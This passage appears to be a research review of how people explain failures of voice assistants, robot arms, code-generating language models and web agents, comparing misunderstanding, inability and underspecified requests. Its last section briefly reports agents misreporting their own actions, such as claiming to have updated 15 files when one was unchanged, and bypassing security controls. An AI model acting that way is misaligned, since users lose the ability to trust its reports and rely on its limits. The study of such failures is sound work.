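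Some of those guesses hint at what people thought was wrong. *Try, Try, Try Again* (Myers, Laris Pardo and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2,800 utterances from 50 DiscoverCal users. After a failure, people typically changed the details of a request before they changed its keyword. For example, someone whose "Plan an event" had failed would be more likely to add "tomorrow at 3 PM" than to replace "plan" with "create". They may have believed the request lacked information, but adding details is also easy to try without any theory of what went wrong, so retries are weak evidence of what people believe.

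### What a misunderstanding does to perceived ability

If people distinguished between an assistant misunderstanding them and being unable to do the task, a misunderstanding might not lower their opinion of its abilities much. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) is a study of trust, but its evidence bears on this. It sorts 199 failures, gathered from 107 American crowd workers, into four types. In an attention failure, the assistant does not wake when called, wakes too late or wakes without being called. In a perception failure, it captures the speech incorrectly. In an understanding failure, it has the right words but maps them to the wrong action or to none. In a response failure, it understands but gives a wrong answer or no answer.

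The crowd workers had trouble with these categories. Although each question described the kind of failure to submit, some workers submitted failures that belonged in other categories, and the researchers had to re-sort them. The researchers had trouble too, since two of them agreed on only 70% of cases in their final round of joint coding.

In one of the failures, a parent asked the assistant to "wake up the twins", a routine set up in advance, and it replied, "Sorry, I don't know that." Baughan and colleagues classified this as a failure of understanding because the routine had worked before, although the reply, taken literally, means the assistant couldn't do the task. Past success is a useful cue, but a person trying a function for the first time doesn't have it.

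The researchers then asked 268 people to read 12 failures each and rate their confidence in the assistant's ability and benevolence from 0 to 100. Ability meant that it could generally respond accurately to commands, and benevolence meant that it was designed to satisfy them. Of the 12 kinds of failure, ambiguous requests left both scores highest, with averages of 62.6 for ability and 67.9 for benevolence. In one example, a user watching a fight asked how old Johnny Walker was, meaning the fighter, and the assistant said when the whisky company was founded. The interviews suggest that users tended to blame themselves for such failures.

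Misunderstandings of clearer requests lowered the assistant's scores much more. After failures such as playing scary sounds when asked for the theme from the film *Halloween*, it averaged 42.4 for ability and 52.9 for benevolence. When it could not match the request to anything, the scores were 45.3 and 52.5. Neither pair of scores was measurably different from those given when the assistant understood the request but gave wrong information (44.0 and 54.3).

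So people thought no better of an assistant's abilities when it had misunderstood them than when it had understood them but got the facts wrong. This doesn't prove that they confused the two failures, because responding accurately to commands requires understanding them. One interviewee, whose assistant kept failing to play songs with Spanish or French titles, reasonably concluded that it had "no ability to understand me in a different language". To separate the causes, a researcher would have to ask about something narrower than general ability, such as whether the assistant could have played the *Halloween* theme.

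### One apology for two causes

Assistants' replies also show the overlap between not understanding a request and not being able to carry it out. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put Alexa speakers in 15 homes for four weeks, with a recorder that kept running for ten seconds after each exchange. Of 2,552 exchanges, 632 (24.8%) contained an error. In 204 of these, Alexa captured the words correctly but misidentified the intent. Another 130 (20.6% of errors) were "limitation errors", in which Alexa captured the words but did not fulfil the request and gave a stock reply, "Sorry, I don't know about that."

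A user can't always tell from Alexa's reply whether it failed to understand the request or lacked the function to fulfil it. Mahmood and colleagues' category of limitation errors doesn't separate the two either, because they define these errors as failures to fulfil a request but later describe them as failures to understand one. In their examples, Alexa says "Sorry, I don't know that" when it makes an error of intent, and says it could not understand the question when it makes a limitation error. About 11% of limitation errors disappeared when the user immediately tried again, so at least some of them were probably not due to a missing function.

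Participants' words and actions after each breakdown suggested that they recognised about 80% of them. But recognising a breakdown is easier than knowing its cause. Participants repeated themselves 373 times, which helps most when the assistant has misheard, though speech recognition caused only 154 of the errors.

One woman did realize that her wording was the problem, but she didn't know what to say instead. When her reminder rang, she told Alexa that she had taken her medicine, and it replied that it didn't know that. "I don't know what I am supposed to say to it," she complained in one exchange. Alexa could stop a reminder if she said "stop" or "cancel". Of 88 failed exchanges about reminders, 69 were attempts to silence one, often with phrases such as "thank you" or "I got it".

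Over a month of practice, the error rate stayed between 20% and 30% each week, and participants became no better at resolving errors. Longer use may help. *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026), a nine-month study of one adult with Down syndrome who used Alexa in Italian, found that the participant retried less often and developed more effective ways of communicating. This is a single case, however, and fewer retries could also mean that the participant had given up.

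Some replies indicate the wrong cause of a failure. In *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants*, Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez (2023) gave Siri and Google Assistant requests that ended in deliberate gibberish, so the true cause of each failure was known. When they asked Siri how long it would take to get from Balmes street to an unintelligible place, it answered, "Sorry, I can't give you traffic to that location." A user who believed this would give up on a request that only needed repeating. However, the experiment did not test how users interpreted the replies.

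People can also mistake something an assistant cannot do for a problem they can fix. Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, look back on a 20-week trial of spoken medication reminders with seven pairs, each made up of an older adult with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner. About 38% of all interactions arose from breakdowns in the conversation. Users repeated and rephrased what they had said. They also told the assistant about changed schedules and pill organisers, as if it only lacked the facts, but it could not make meaningful use of them. The researchers inferred this from the logs, and some users may have been talking to the device without expecting it to learn anything.

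### Assistants built on language models

Language models should make wording matter less. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah (2026), in *VoiceAlign*, placed one between the speaker and an older voice-control system that demanded exact phrases, so that it could rewrite each command into the required form. In a test with 12 people, command failures fell by half. The system's functions had not changed, so many of the earlier failures were not inabilities. (The rewriting may not deserve all the credit, because the new layer also gave people more time to speak and showed them visual feedback.)

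But a language model can also make it harder to see that an assistant cannot do a task. *MIST* (2026) tested smart-home assistants on requests that included devices the home did not have. Google's Gemini 2.5 models, now well behind the current ones, got more than 70% of these cases wrong, often by attempting some action instead of saying that the device was absent. *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (2026) describes a similar problem in a voice interface for exploring network diagrams. The system sometimes treated an unusual command as the nearest action it could perform. When a command was at the edge of what the system could do, the result could look correct even though it was not the operation the user had asked for.

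If a woman asks such an assistant to turn off a fan that isn't connected and it turns off a lamp instead, she will probably think it misheard her. The failure fits neither of the earlier definitions, and rephrasing the request won't stop the fan. With the old apology, she had to guess between the causes, but seeing the lamp go off gives her a reason to pick the wrong one.

Both of these error analyses examine what the systems did, not how users explained it. There is still little direct evidence from homes. Mahmood and colleagues added a ChatGPT-based option to Alexa for the last two weeks of their study, but only four of the 15 households tried it, and most of the errors came from Alexa's handling of speech or from trouble leaving the ChatGPT mode. Zubatiy and colleagues are in the early stages of installing a language-model companion called Robin in the apartments of older adults in an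 assisted living community.

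## How people explain the failures of robots they watch

When a voice assistant fails, the user often hears only an apology. A person watching a robot can see whether it reaches for the wrong object or fumbles the right one, which should make it easier to tell whether the robot misunderstood the request or could not carry it out. But researchers have mostly measured how much people trust the robot after a failure, and have less often asked what people think went wrong.

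### Betting on a robot arm

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, came close to staging failures of both kinds, misunderstanding the task and being unable to do it. They showed 326 people, recruited online and aged 18 to 78, videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a disposable plastic water bottle in the trash. The researchers classified the robot's failures using Reason's terms.

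In the slip, the gripper does not open, so the arm pushes the bottle instead of picking it up. In the lapse, the arm moves to the bottle, freezes for 15 seconds and returns to its resting position. In the three mistakes, the arm moves smoothly but handles the wrong object, putting a reusable thermos or a stapler in the trash, or a marker pen in a mug. Five more videos show the same failures followed immediately by a success, and one shows only a success. Each participant saw one of these eleven videos and then two more successes.

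Participants started with $10. Before each video, they bet $2 on either the robot or a fair coin and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The reliability score is this rating, positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin. For example, someone who bets on the robot with a confidence of 4 scores +4. If they see the robot fail and then bet on the coin with a confidence of 2, they score −2, a change of −6.

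People who want to keep their money should bet on the robot rather than the coin only if they think it has a better than even chance of succeeding, so their choice is a fairly good sign of what they expect. The confidence rating is weaker evidence because no money depends on it, and because someone can be certain that the coin is the better bet while putting the robot's chances at 45%.

The table gives the average change in score after the first video.

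| Failure | Change if the video ended there | Change if a success followed |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: marker in the mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | | +1.31 |

The slip and the lapse did the most damage, but the averages in the middle column are imprecise, with about 30 people per video and standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9. A test for any difference among the five failures gave p = 0.034. Correcting for the three tests that Violette and colleagues had planned raised this to 0.068, above their threshold of 0.05. They call this weak evidence but conclude without qualification that slips are the most harmful.

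The test also doesn't show which failures differ from each other. The gap between the slip and the marker mistake is 1.72 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so chance could easily have produced it. The gap between the slip and the thermos mistake is nearly three times its standard error, but many people did not see the thermos video as a failure.

### What viewers thought had happened

Of the people who saw only the thermos go into the trash, 42% (about 11 of 26) said the robot had succeeded, although the plastic bottle was still on the table. The betting prompt mentioned only "the water bottle", which could also describe a thermos, so some of them may have understood the task differently from the researchers. Violette and colleagues added the stapler and the marker because of this result.

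After the first video, participants also answered yes/no questions about what they had seen. To identify slips, the researchers asked whether the robot had "difficulty physically moving the water bottle". Of the 326 participants, 95 (29%) gave an answer that did not match the video, mostly by saying yes when the video showed another kind of failure. Mismatches were less common on the questions meant to identify lapses (13%) and mistakes (17%).

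Violette and colleagues suggest that people see "cognitive" failures as physical breakdowns. The wording of the question makes this less certain, because an arm that freezes above a bottle has literally had difficulty moving it. The 29% figure covers all participants, including those who saw no failure, so it is not the share of wrong-goal failures that people blamed on a physical fault. The researchers also did not ask participants whether the robot knew what it was supposed to do.

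If people thought the arm in the mistake videos had trouble handling objects, it is odd that they marked it down less than the arm that slipped. Perhaps those who reported physical difficulty did lower their scores and the others did not. Comparing the two groups' bets would test this. Or people may have said yes to the question about physical difficulty without believing the arm was faulty. One participant who saw the stapler video believed in the robot's abilities but was "not so sure it will pick up the right item", a nearly correct description of a wrong-goal failure.

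The reasons people gave for their bets also suggest that they did not hold some of the mistakes against the robot. Of the 30 people who saw the slip, 14 cited past failure as a reason to bet against the robot, as did 12 of the 28 who saw the lapse, but only five of the 26 who saw the thermos and three of the 30 who saw the stapler did so. The paper gives no such count for the marker. But across all five failures, 54 of 145 people gave past failure as their main reason, which would leave about 20 of the 31 who saw the marker if the researchers coded both counts the same way. In that case, people were lenient about a wrong object in the right place, but not about a different task.

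### Disobedience

Some participants thought the robot was disobeying when it put the marker in the mug. The paper does not report how many. These participants were partly right, because the robot was capable and was doing something other than its task. But they assumed it was refusing the request, when it might have misunderstood.

Earlier work suggests that a robot's movements can prompt this kind of explanation. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) applied Weiner's distinction between ability and effort to a small humanoid robot. They showed 63 people videos of it failing at simple tasks. In one task, the robot either dropped a toy giraffe on the way to a box or gripped it properly and then threw it away. On five-point scales, people who saw failures like the throw thought the robot had more control over its behaviour (2.80, against 2.12 for failures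 like the drop) and blamed it more (2.04, against 1.55), but they were no angrier with it and no less willing to let it try again.

Even the higher blame score is low, so few people can have held the robot fully responsible. van der Woerdt and Haselager also did not separately check whether viewers saw the throw as a lack of effort. Throwing a toy is more surprising than dropping one, and the effect on blame disappeared when they controlled for how predictable the robot seemed. Expressive movement may also matter, because it can make an error look like a social violation instead of a malfunction (Fortune, 2026).

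### Why a wrong object need not mean a misreading

Suppose a robot working on its own put the stapler in the trash. It might have misread the instruction as being about the stapler. Or it might have understood that it should find the bottle but been unable to, because its vision software identified the stapler as a bottle. The two videos could look identical. Poor vision is a less likely explanation for the marker video, because the robot would have had to confuse a marker with a bottle and also a mug with a trash can. That video is therefore the experiment's best example of a wrong goal.

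Participants did not know that a person was steering the arm by remote control in every video. Violette and colleagues staged each failure, so the robot had no real misunderstanding or faulty vision to identify. If a participant had blamed the stapler mistake on the robot's eyesight, nobody could have marked that answer right or wrong.

Watching a video also differs from giving an instruction. Participants read a description of the task but did not word the request themselves, so they had no reason to wonder whether they had been unclear. Interviews with users of voice assistants suggest that people often blame themselves when their request was ambiguous. Participants also could not stop the arm as it reached for the stapler, repeat the request and see whether that helped, as someone in the room could.

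### Judging reliability and judging cause

A bet shows whether someone expects the robot to succeed next time. That expectation depends on what they think caused the failure, but also on whether they think the cause will recur. With *M* for misreading, *I* for inability and *S* for success on the next attempt, and assuming that these are the only two causes,

P(*S*) = P(*S* | *M*) P(*M*) + P(*S* | *I*) P(*I*).

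Two viewers can disagree about why a robot failed and still have reason to make the same bet. In an invented example, one viewer is 80% sure that the robot misread its task, and gives it a 0.4 chance of succeeding next time if it misread the task and 0.1 if it was unable to do it. The other is 80% sure that the robot was unable to do the task, and puts those chances at 0.9 and 0.2. The first viewer's overall estimate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.34, and the second's is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34, so both should bet on the coin.

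Participants in the experiment seem to have based their bets on the robot's latest performance. When a success came immediately after a failure, the average score rose regardless of the type of failure, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those for a success alone. After two more successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Betting this way is sensible, because a success is good evidence that the robot can do the task, but people can do it without deciding why the robot failed earlier.

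### Working beside the robot

People who worked with a robot in person ranked its failures differently. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people in Melbourne, mostly students and university staff, took turns with a robot to place puzzle pieces on a printed outline. None reported experience working with robots or formal training in programming. The robot sometimes froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it had succeeded.

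The 36 participants who saw all three failures ranked the misplaced triangle and the failed grip as about equally severe, and the freeze as the least severe. In the betting experiment, however, freezing did a lot of damage. The consequences may explain the difference, since the robot in Melbourne finished placing its piece after the pause, while the arm in the video left the bottle on the table.

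Participants' reasons partly show what they thought had gone wrong. One said that a failed grip "could be passed off as a mechanical issue", and another thought the freeze was processing time. The misplaced triangle made one person suspect that they had misread the puzzle, which someone who only watches a robot has less reason to suspect. Participants did not reach all of these explanations on their own, because the robot sometimes announced what had gone wrong as part of a test of its apologies and explanations.

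### Mixed results on trust

Other researchers have compared error types by asking about trust, with mixed results. *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust* (Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, 2019) reports two laboratory studies that found no significant difference in trust between technical errors and errors of judgment.

In one study, a robot guided 100 people through building a toy car. For some, it knocked parts off the table. For others, it gave a wrong instruction at the start that made the last step impossible. People who saw either error trusted the robot less than people who saw none, but the type of error made no significant difference to trust or to whether they wanted to work with the robot again. In the other study, 60 people were split equally into three groups. The robot knocked over a pile of objects in front of the first group, got the experimenter's gender wrong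 in front of the second, and made no error with the third. Flook and colleagues measured how close people would come to the robot and again found no significant difference between the errors. People walked closer to the robot after it knocked over the objects than when it made no error, so distance may not be a good measure of trust.

These results don't show that people treat all errors alike. The toy car study had 33 people for each type of error, so it could have missed a modest difference. Flook and colleagues also note that little was at stake, that many participants probably enjoyed meeting a robot whatever it did, and that some may have been rating the experimenters without realising it. Zhang (2021) did find some effects of failure type on trust, in an online experiment on logic, semantic and syntax failures with 743 observations. None of the errors in Flook's studies was a misread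 request, so we can learn little from them about misreading in particular.

A single trust score can also hide differences because it combines judgments about a robot's skill and its intentions. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that integrity failures reduced moral trust more, while competence failures affected trust in the robot's performance.

### When people know the cause

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, show how much a single score can leave out. In their study, 44 students, most of them Dutch, acted as scouts in simulated military missions. Each followed a virtual partner, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, that was supposed to detect explosives. After an explosion startled the student, the partner gave a reason for the failure. In one mission it said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and in the other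 it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity from 1 to 5.

| When students rated the partner | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explosion | 4.0 to 4.2 | 3.8 to 4.0 | 3.9 to 4.1 |
| After the explosion, before any explanation | 2.4 | 3.1 to 3.2 | 3.0 to 3.1 |
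| After it blamed the sensor | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| After it said it chose speed | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

Students rated their partner's ability almost the same under both explanations, even though one admitted a technical weakness, but their ratings of its benevolence differed by more than a point. Asking only about ability would have missed how differently they felt about the two causes. The pattern was similar for human and robot partners, though with 22 students in each group, the experiment could not detect small differences.

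Before any explanation was given, the explosion lowered the students' opinion of the partner's ability about twice as much as their opinion of its benevolence or integrity. They may have first suspected that the partner couldn't do the task, but detecting explosives was its job, so an explosion would probably have lowered their opinion of its ability whatever they thought the cause was.

The partner stated the cause, so the experiment can't show whether students would have worked it out for themselves. The deliberate choice is also not a clear case of misunderstanding, because the students were ordered to search the area as thoroughly and as quickly as possible, and the partner knowingly put speed ahead of their safety.

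Some students also separated the partner from its equipment. One wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." Kox and colleagues think this may be one reason why ability ratings recovered after the partner blamed its sensor. It also complicates asking people whether a robot was able to do a task, because two people who agree that the sensor failed might give opposite answers if only one of them counts the sensor as part of the robot.

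## How people explain the failures of chatbots, coding assistants and agents

Someone watching a robot throw away a stapler can at least see that it picked up the wrong object. A chatbot user sees only text, and someone using a coding assistant may be unable to read the program it writes. Written requests have one advantage for researchers, who can change a word or add a fact and resend the request hundreds of times. One group in the United States did this to compare what beginning programmers thought had gone wrong with what actually had.

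### What the beginners thought

In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), Nguyen, Babe and colleagues gave 120 students at three selective American institutions eight small programming problems each. The students had finished an introductory programming course but had taken no later one, so they were beginners but not complete non-experts. Each problem showed the name of a function (a small program that turns inputs into an output) and a few examples of what it should return. Students described the function in English, and the AI model Codex, presented as a cartoon cow called Charlie, wrote the code. The website then ran the code on the examples and showed which ones failed. After a failure, students could edit their description or move on.

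The students eventually solved 57% of their problems, but on average only 24% of their attempts worked. One student needed 32 attempts to solve a single problem.

Nguyen and colleagues had solved every problem with Codex beforehand to make sure that a working description existed. So the model could write all of these programs, and a student who concluded that Charlie couldn't do a problem would have been wrong.

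Few students seem to have concluded that. When interviewers asked what problems they had run into, the most common theme was "Charlie doesn't understand me", with 91 mentions. In 23 of these, students complained that Charlie had failed to understand a good description. The generated code came up 59 times, and the students' own struggles, such as not understanding the problem, 41 times. These numbers are only a rough guide to what students would have named as the cause, because the researchers worded the theme and the interviewers asked about problems in general, not about why particular attempts had failed.

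Students also had theories about how Charlie worked. The most common, which 46 of them described, was that it looked for keywords. If it did, a description might fail because it lacked technical words, and 31 students reported that their descriptions became more technical over the session. One of them admitted that "there wasn't really any evidence behind that".

Codex could write different programs from the same description, which made it harder for students to learn from experience. Students resubmitted an unchanged description 107 times, and 86 of these resubmissions produced a substantially different function. Eight times, the new function succeeded where the previous one had failed. "If I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?" one student asked. A student who had changed a word before resubmitting would probably have thought the new word made the difference.

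Some failures had causes that students could hardly have guessed. Codex produced 196 programs with syntax errors, and in 169 of them the interface had let the model write too little or too much. Students gave up after 44 of these errors.

### What the requests lacked

*Substance Beats Style* (2024), by Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, tested the causes directly. It reexamined 1,749 prompts (the descriptions that 80 students had written in the experiment) to find out whether the students had used the wrong words or left out facts that the model needed.

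To test the effect of the students' vocabulary, the researchers marked every reference in the prompts to 12 programming concepts, such as lists and loops. They then replaced the students' terms for one concept at a time with other terms, some standard and some not, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They ran each version 200 times on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. If poor vocabulary had caused the failures, standard terms should have fixed some of the failing prompts, but correcting the terminology brought no reliable gain. Two of the 65 substitutions slightly raised the larger model's success rate, but chance alone could easily produce that in 130 comparisons, and one of the two helpful terms was the everyday word "change".

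Wrong terms could lower success rates, though, when they changed the meaning of the prompt. Success rates fell when "print" replaced "return", because printing a result on the screen is not the same as returning it, and when "set" replaced "list", because a set is a different type of data in Python.

Students who thought that Charlie wanted technical language had noticed a real pattern, since prompts with standard terms did succeed more often. But the terms weren't the reason, and fixing them didn't help, because prompts with non-standard terms tended to be weak in other ways. Lucchetti and colleagues report that in a replication by Feldman and Anderson, students who had never programmed also saw wording as a barrier.

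To test whether missing facts mattered, experienced programming teachers listed what a model would need to know for each of 33 problems. They then marked which of these facts each prompt contained in 303 sequences of attempts. The final prompt in a sequence succeeded 86% of the time when it contained every fact and 40% of the time when it lacked at least one.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the word substitutions, because nobody added or removed facts at random. The teachers also compiled their lists partly by reading successful prompts, which may exaggerate how much the listed facts matter. But the 40% probably overstates how well incomplete prompts work, because most of the successes that the team inspected could be explained in other ways. For example, some students had copied the expected answers into the prompt, and some function names revealed the missing fact.

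The histories of individual students are more convincing. Some students got stuck in cycles, editing the prompt but getting a program with the same wrong results. Those who entered a cycle solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those who didn't. The prompt was missing a fact in 90% of the edits within cycles, yet 75% of the edits only revised what it already contained. Of the 44 sequences that escaped a cycle, 13 escaped when the student added a new fact, 20 when the student added detail to an existing one, and only seven after a trivial edit.

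### A grocery bill

One of the problems asked for a function that computes a grocery bill from a list of items and a tax rate. The first example had six eggs at $0.99 each, one milk at $1.49 and two loaves of bread at $3.50 each, with 7% tax. The expected answer was 15.44. One student told the model to multiply each quantity by its price, add up the results and multiply the total by one plus the tax rate. This gives

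(6 × 0.99 + 1 × 1.49 + 2 × 3.50) × 1.07 = 14.43 × 1.07 = 15.4401,

which did not match, so the attempt failed. The student then added a sentence about shortening the number to two decimal places, and the next program passed every test.

Codex had received the function's name and description, but not the examples. The true cause of the failure was an underspecified request. The first description did not mention rounding, which Codex could do, as the second attempt showed.

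One could argue that Codex misread the request, because a bill obviously comes in whole cents and Codex should have rounded it. I don't think the definitions can settle this, because it depends on how much a user may reasonably leave unsaid. A better model might well round the bill without being told.

Most students who tried this problem solved it in two attempts by adding the missing fact. One student who never solved it started with a prompt that lacked only a few details, including the rounding. The student made a trivial change, then expanded the description of the list's structure, which was already good enough, then added a missing fact other than the rounding and gave up. Many others had reached the same point and succeeded once they mentioned rounding.

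Neither paper reports how this student explained the failure. Suppose the student said that Charlie didn't understand. If the only options on a questionnaire were "it misunderstood me" and "it couldn't do it", that answer would count as correct, because Codex could round, but it would count as wrong if "I left something out" were also an option. The third option matters because someone who feels misunderstood may just say the same thing more clearly, whereas someone who suspects they left something out will look for the missing fact.

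Many students did suspect that they had left something out. When asked what they did after a failure, 48 said that they added detail, and one, who had forgotten to ask for a capital letter, called it "my silly mistake". Neither study matches a student's complaint with the cause of that student's failure, so we can't tell how often students were right or which causes they confused. The two studies show only that students most often complained about Charlie's understanding, while the later team found that the main cause of failure was missing information.

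A few of the failures do look like real misreadings. One prompt asked for the total mass of the planets in a collection that was itself called "planets", and told the model to count an entry "if the key is a planet". The model wrote code that checked whether each entry was in the collection, so it would have counted every entry. To the student, this would have looked much like the missing rounding, since both produce a wrong number.

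The version of Codex in these studies was the most capable code model available when Nguyen and colleagues began their pilot in November 2022. Lucchetti and colleagues found that the students' prompts were still hard for Llama 3.1, released in 2024, but that model is now old too. Today's models write much better code and may correctly fill many ordinary gaps in a prompt, but they can't reliably guess a missing fact when more than one answer is plausible, as Trinh and colleagues' database tasks illustrate.

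### When an agent gets stuck

Students in these experiments knew they had failed and could see the resulting program, but an agent may work for many minutes on websites and files before the user sees a result. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people try two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each person did two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday or making slides for a talk, while thinking aloud.

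Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent because it suspected a bot. Operator usually froze and gave no error message. Many participants didn't realise anything was wrong. Others thought the website was incompatible with Operator, that their computer's security settings were to blame, or that they had made an error themselves. "I didn't realize it was failing," said one, who added that this "could just be my own ignorance".

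Shome and colleagues call these causes arbitrary, which seems a little harsh. A website that blocks automated visitors is, for the user's purposes, incompatible with Operator, so people who gave this explanation were close to the truth. However, the researchers describe bot protection only as a potential cause of some of the freezes, and they don't report how many people gave each explanation. The interviewer asked people who were stuck what they thought was happening, so some may have come up with an explanation only because they were asked.

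Wrong explanations would still have led people to try the wrong fixes. Rewording a request doesn't unblock a website, and a user who wrongly blames her security settings may switch them off.

Some participants also misunderstood a request for help. Operator needed them to sign in to Google Slides and then hand back control so it could make the slides, but they thought they had to make the slides themselves. One complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me".

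Another participant asked for slides about bats and got a series of photographs with hardly any text. "It thinks I'm an expert at bats," the participant said. That may be right, but the paper does not quote the request. If the participant did not mention how much they knew about bats, the agent had to guess, and the better explanation is that the request was underspecified. A third participant described that kind of failure well: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

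For *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues read 221 Reddit posts about agents that operate a screen and interviewed 14 users, most of whom had technical jobs or were students. They sorted the problems people reported into categories that included misread instructions, gaps in knowledge and failures of execution.

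One interviewee asked an agent to open a spreadsheet application and create a file, and the agent made a survey instead. Another wanted an agent to use a car's settings screen, which had icons but no text, but the agent could not recognise the symbol for a heated seat. A Reddit user noticed that an agent would give (637, 20) as the point it was about to click and then click on (1274, 40). Both coordinates were exactly doubled, so this looks like a scaling fault rather than a misunderstanding. The user could see the mismatch because the agent displayed its target before it clicked.

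Other cases are harder to classify. When an interviewee asked for the Edge browser, the agent repeatedly opened Feishu, a program that looks similar. The user might reasonably have thought the agent misunderstood the name. Zhang and colleagues attributed the error to visual confusion, which would make it more like the robot that mistakes a stapler for a bottle. But they relied on users' accounts and did not read logs or rerun the tasks, so their categories describe how failures appeared to users and can't be taken as the actual causes.

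Users can sometimes test why an AI failed by rewording their request. One interviewee found that an agent did not respond properly when told to open a VPN (a program that reroutes an internet connection), but succeeded when told which program to open and which item to click. The agent could evidently open the program. It is less clear whether it had misread the earlier instruction, because the new one also contained more information. This often happens when researchers reword a request too.

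### Noticing comes first

A user who doesn't notice a failure can't explain it. Write *N* for noticing a failure and *C* for correctly explaining it. Then, for someone whom nobody has told about the failure,

P(*C*) = P(*N*) × P(*C* | *N*).

A user who notices half of an agent's failures and correctly explains 60% of those has explained only 30% of all the failures. Most of the studies described so far measure roughly how well people explain failures they already know about, because they show people a failure or ask about one they remember. Nguyen and colleagues' website tested every program, so students hardly ever had to notice a failure themselves.

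Members of the same group also studied how beginners cope without that help. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), Zi, Li and colleagues gave 32 students, who had also taken only one programming course, five tasks each. In each task, the students read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then read a language model's program and predicted what it would actually return. Half of the programs had bugs, and the researchers warned students about this.

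One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and sort the results. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it would return "dog" and "cat". To notice the error, a student has to follow what the code does and ignore what it is supposed to do.

Students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the programs. Twenty-nine of the 32 students gave the intended answer at least once for a program that would have returned something else. Only three students said they had assumed the code would work. Some of the other 26 may instead have been unable to read the code and given the answer they already had. Eighteen students said the programs contained Python features they didn't know.

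Students who noticed that something was wrong did not always find the right explanation. Half of the students (16) reported that a program seemed faulty but that they couldn't predict what it would do. Ten of them could point to the conflict between the code and the description, and the other six couldn't connect the bug to what the program was meant to do. One student saw a mismatch and blamed the researchers' example, which was correct. Zi and colleagues measured whether students could predict outputs, which is different from explaining a failure, but someone who can't follow a program has little chance of finding out why it is wrong.

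### Failures that leave no trace in the conversation

Many chatbot failures in ordinary conversations seem to pass without comment. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof analysed about 21,000 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. They used other language models to label each conversation for signs of failure and for the user's fluency, meaning skill in working with AI. They counted a failure as visible if the conversation contained an open sign of it, such as the user objecting.

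Among the least fluent users, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and 12% of those failures were visible. Among the most fluent, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 59% of those failures were visible. Fluent users took on harder tasks, which helps explain why more of their conversations contained failures. The least fluent users had about 21 entirely invisible failures per 100 conversations, and the most fluent had about 14. Some failures were only partly visible. The two groups' numbers of invisible failures therefore differed less than the 12% and 59% suggest.

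The link between fluency and visible failures also has a circularity problem. The model rated users as more fluent if they did things such as refine a request over several turns, and less fluent if they passively accepted answers. Someone who objects to a bad answer is therefore likely to be rated as more fluent, and the objection also makes the failure visible. Potts and Sudhof found that fluency still predicted visible failures after they controlled for conversation length, task difficulty and the number of fluent behaviours, but the fluency rating still came from the same conversation. Silence is also ambiguous, since a user may have noticed the failure and left.

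In one of their categories, the "silent mismatch", the model misreads the user's goal and pursues a different one, but its answer is plausible enough that nobody mentions a problem and the conversation continues. An inability can also go unnoticed if the model makes up an answer and the user believes it. Surveys of the failures people remember will miss both.

### Serious failures and hidden ones

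Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked whether people expect to notice the failures that matter most. The researchers first sorted failures reported on Reddit into 23 categories, such as an agent ignoring an instruction or claiming to have done something it had not done. They then recruited 73 experienced users of agents, 45% of whom worked in software engineering. Each participant read short scenarios for five categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

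Across the 23 categories, participants tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Bypassing a security control was among the failures rated most serious, and agents misreporting their own actions was also rated serious and hard to notice. In one such report, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files, but the user later found that one was unchanged.

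The ratings measure how noticeable people expect a failure to be, not whether they would notice it themselves. Participants had just read a scenario that revealed the failure, and they may have considered some failures serious because they were hidden. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible, but this is partly inevitable because people can't report failures they missed.

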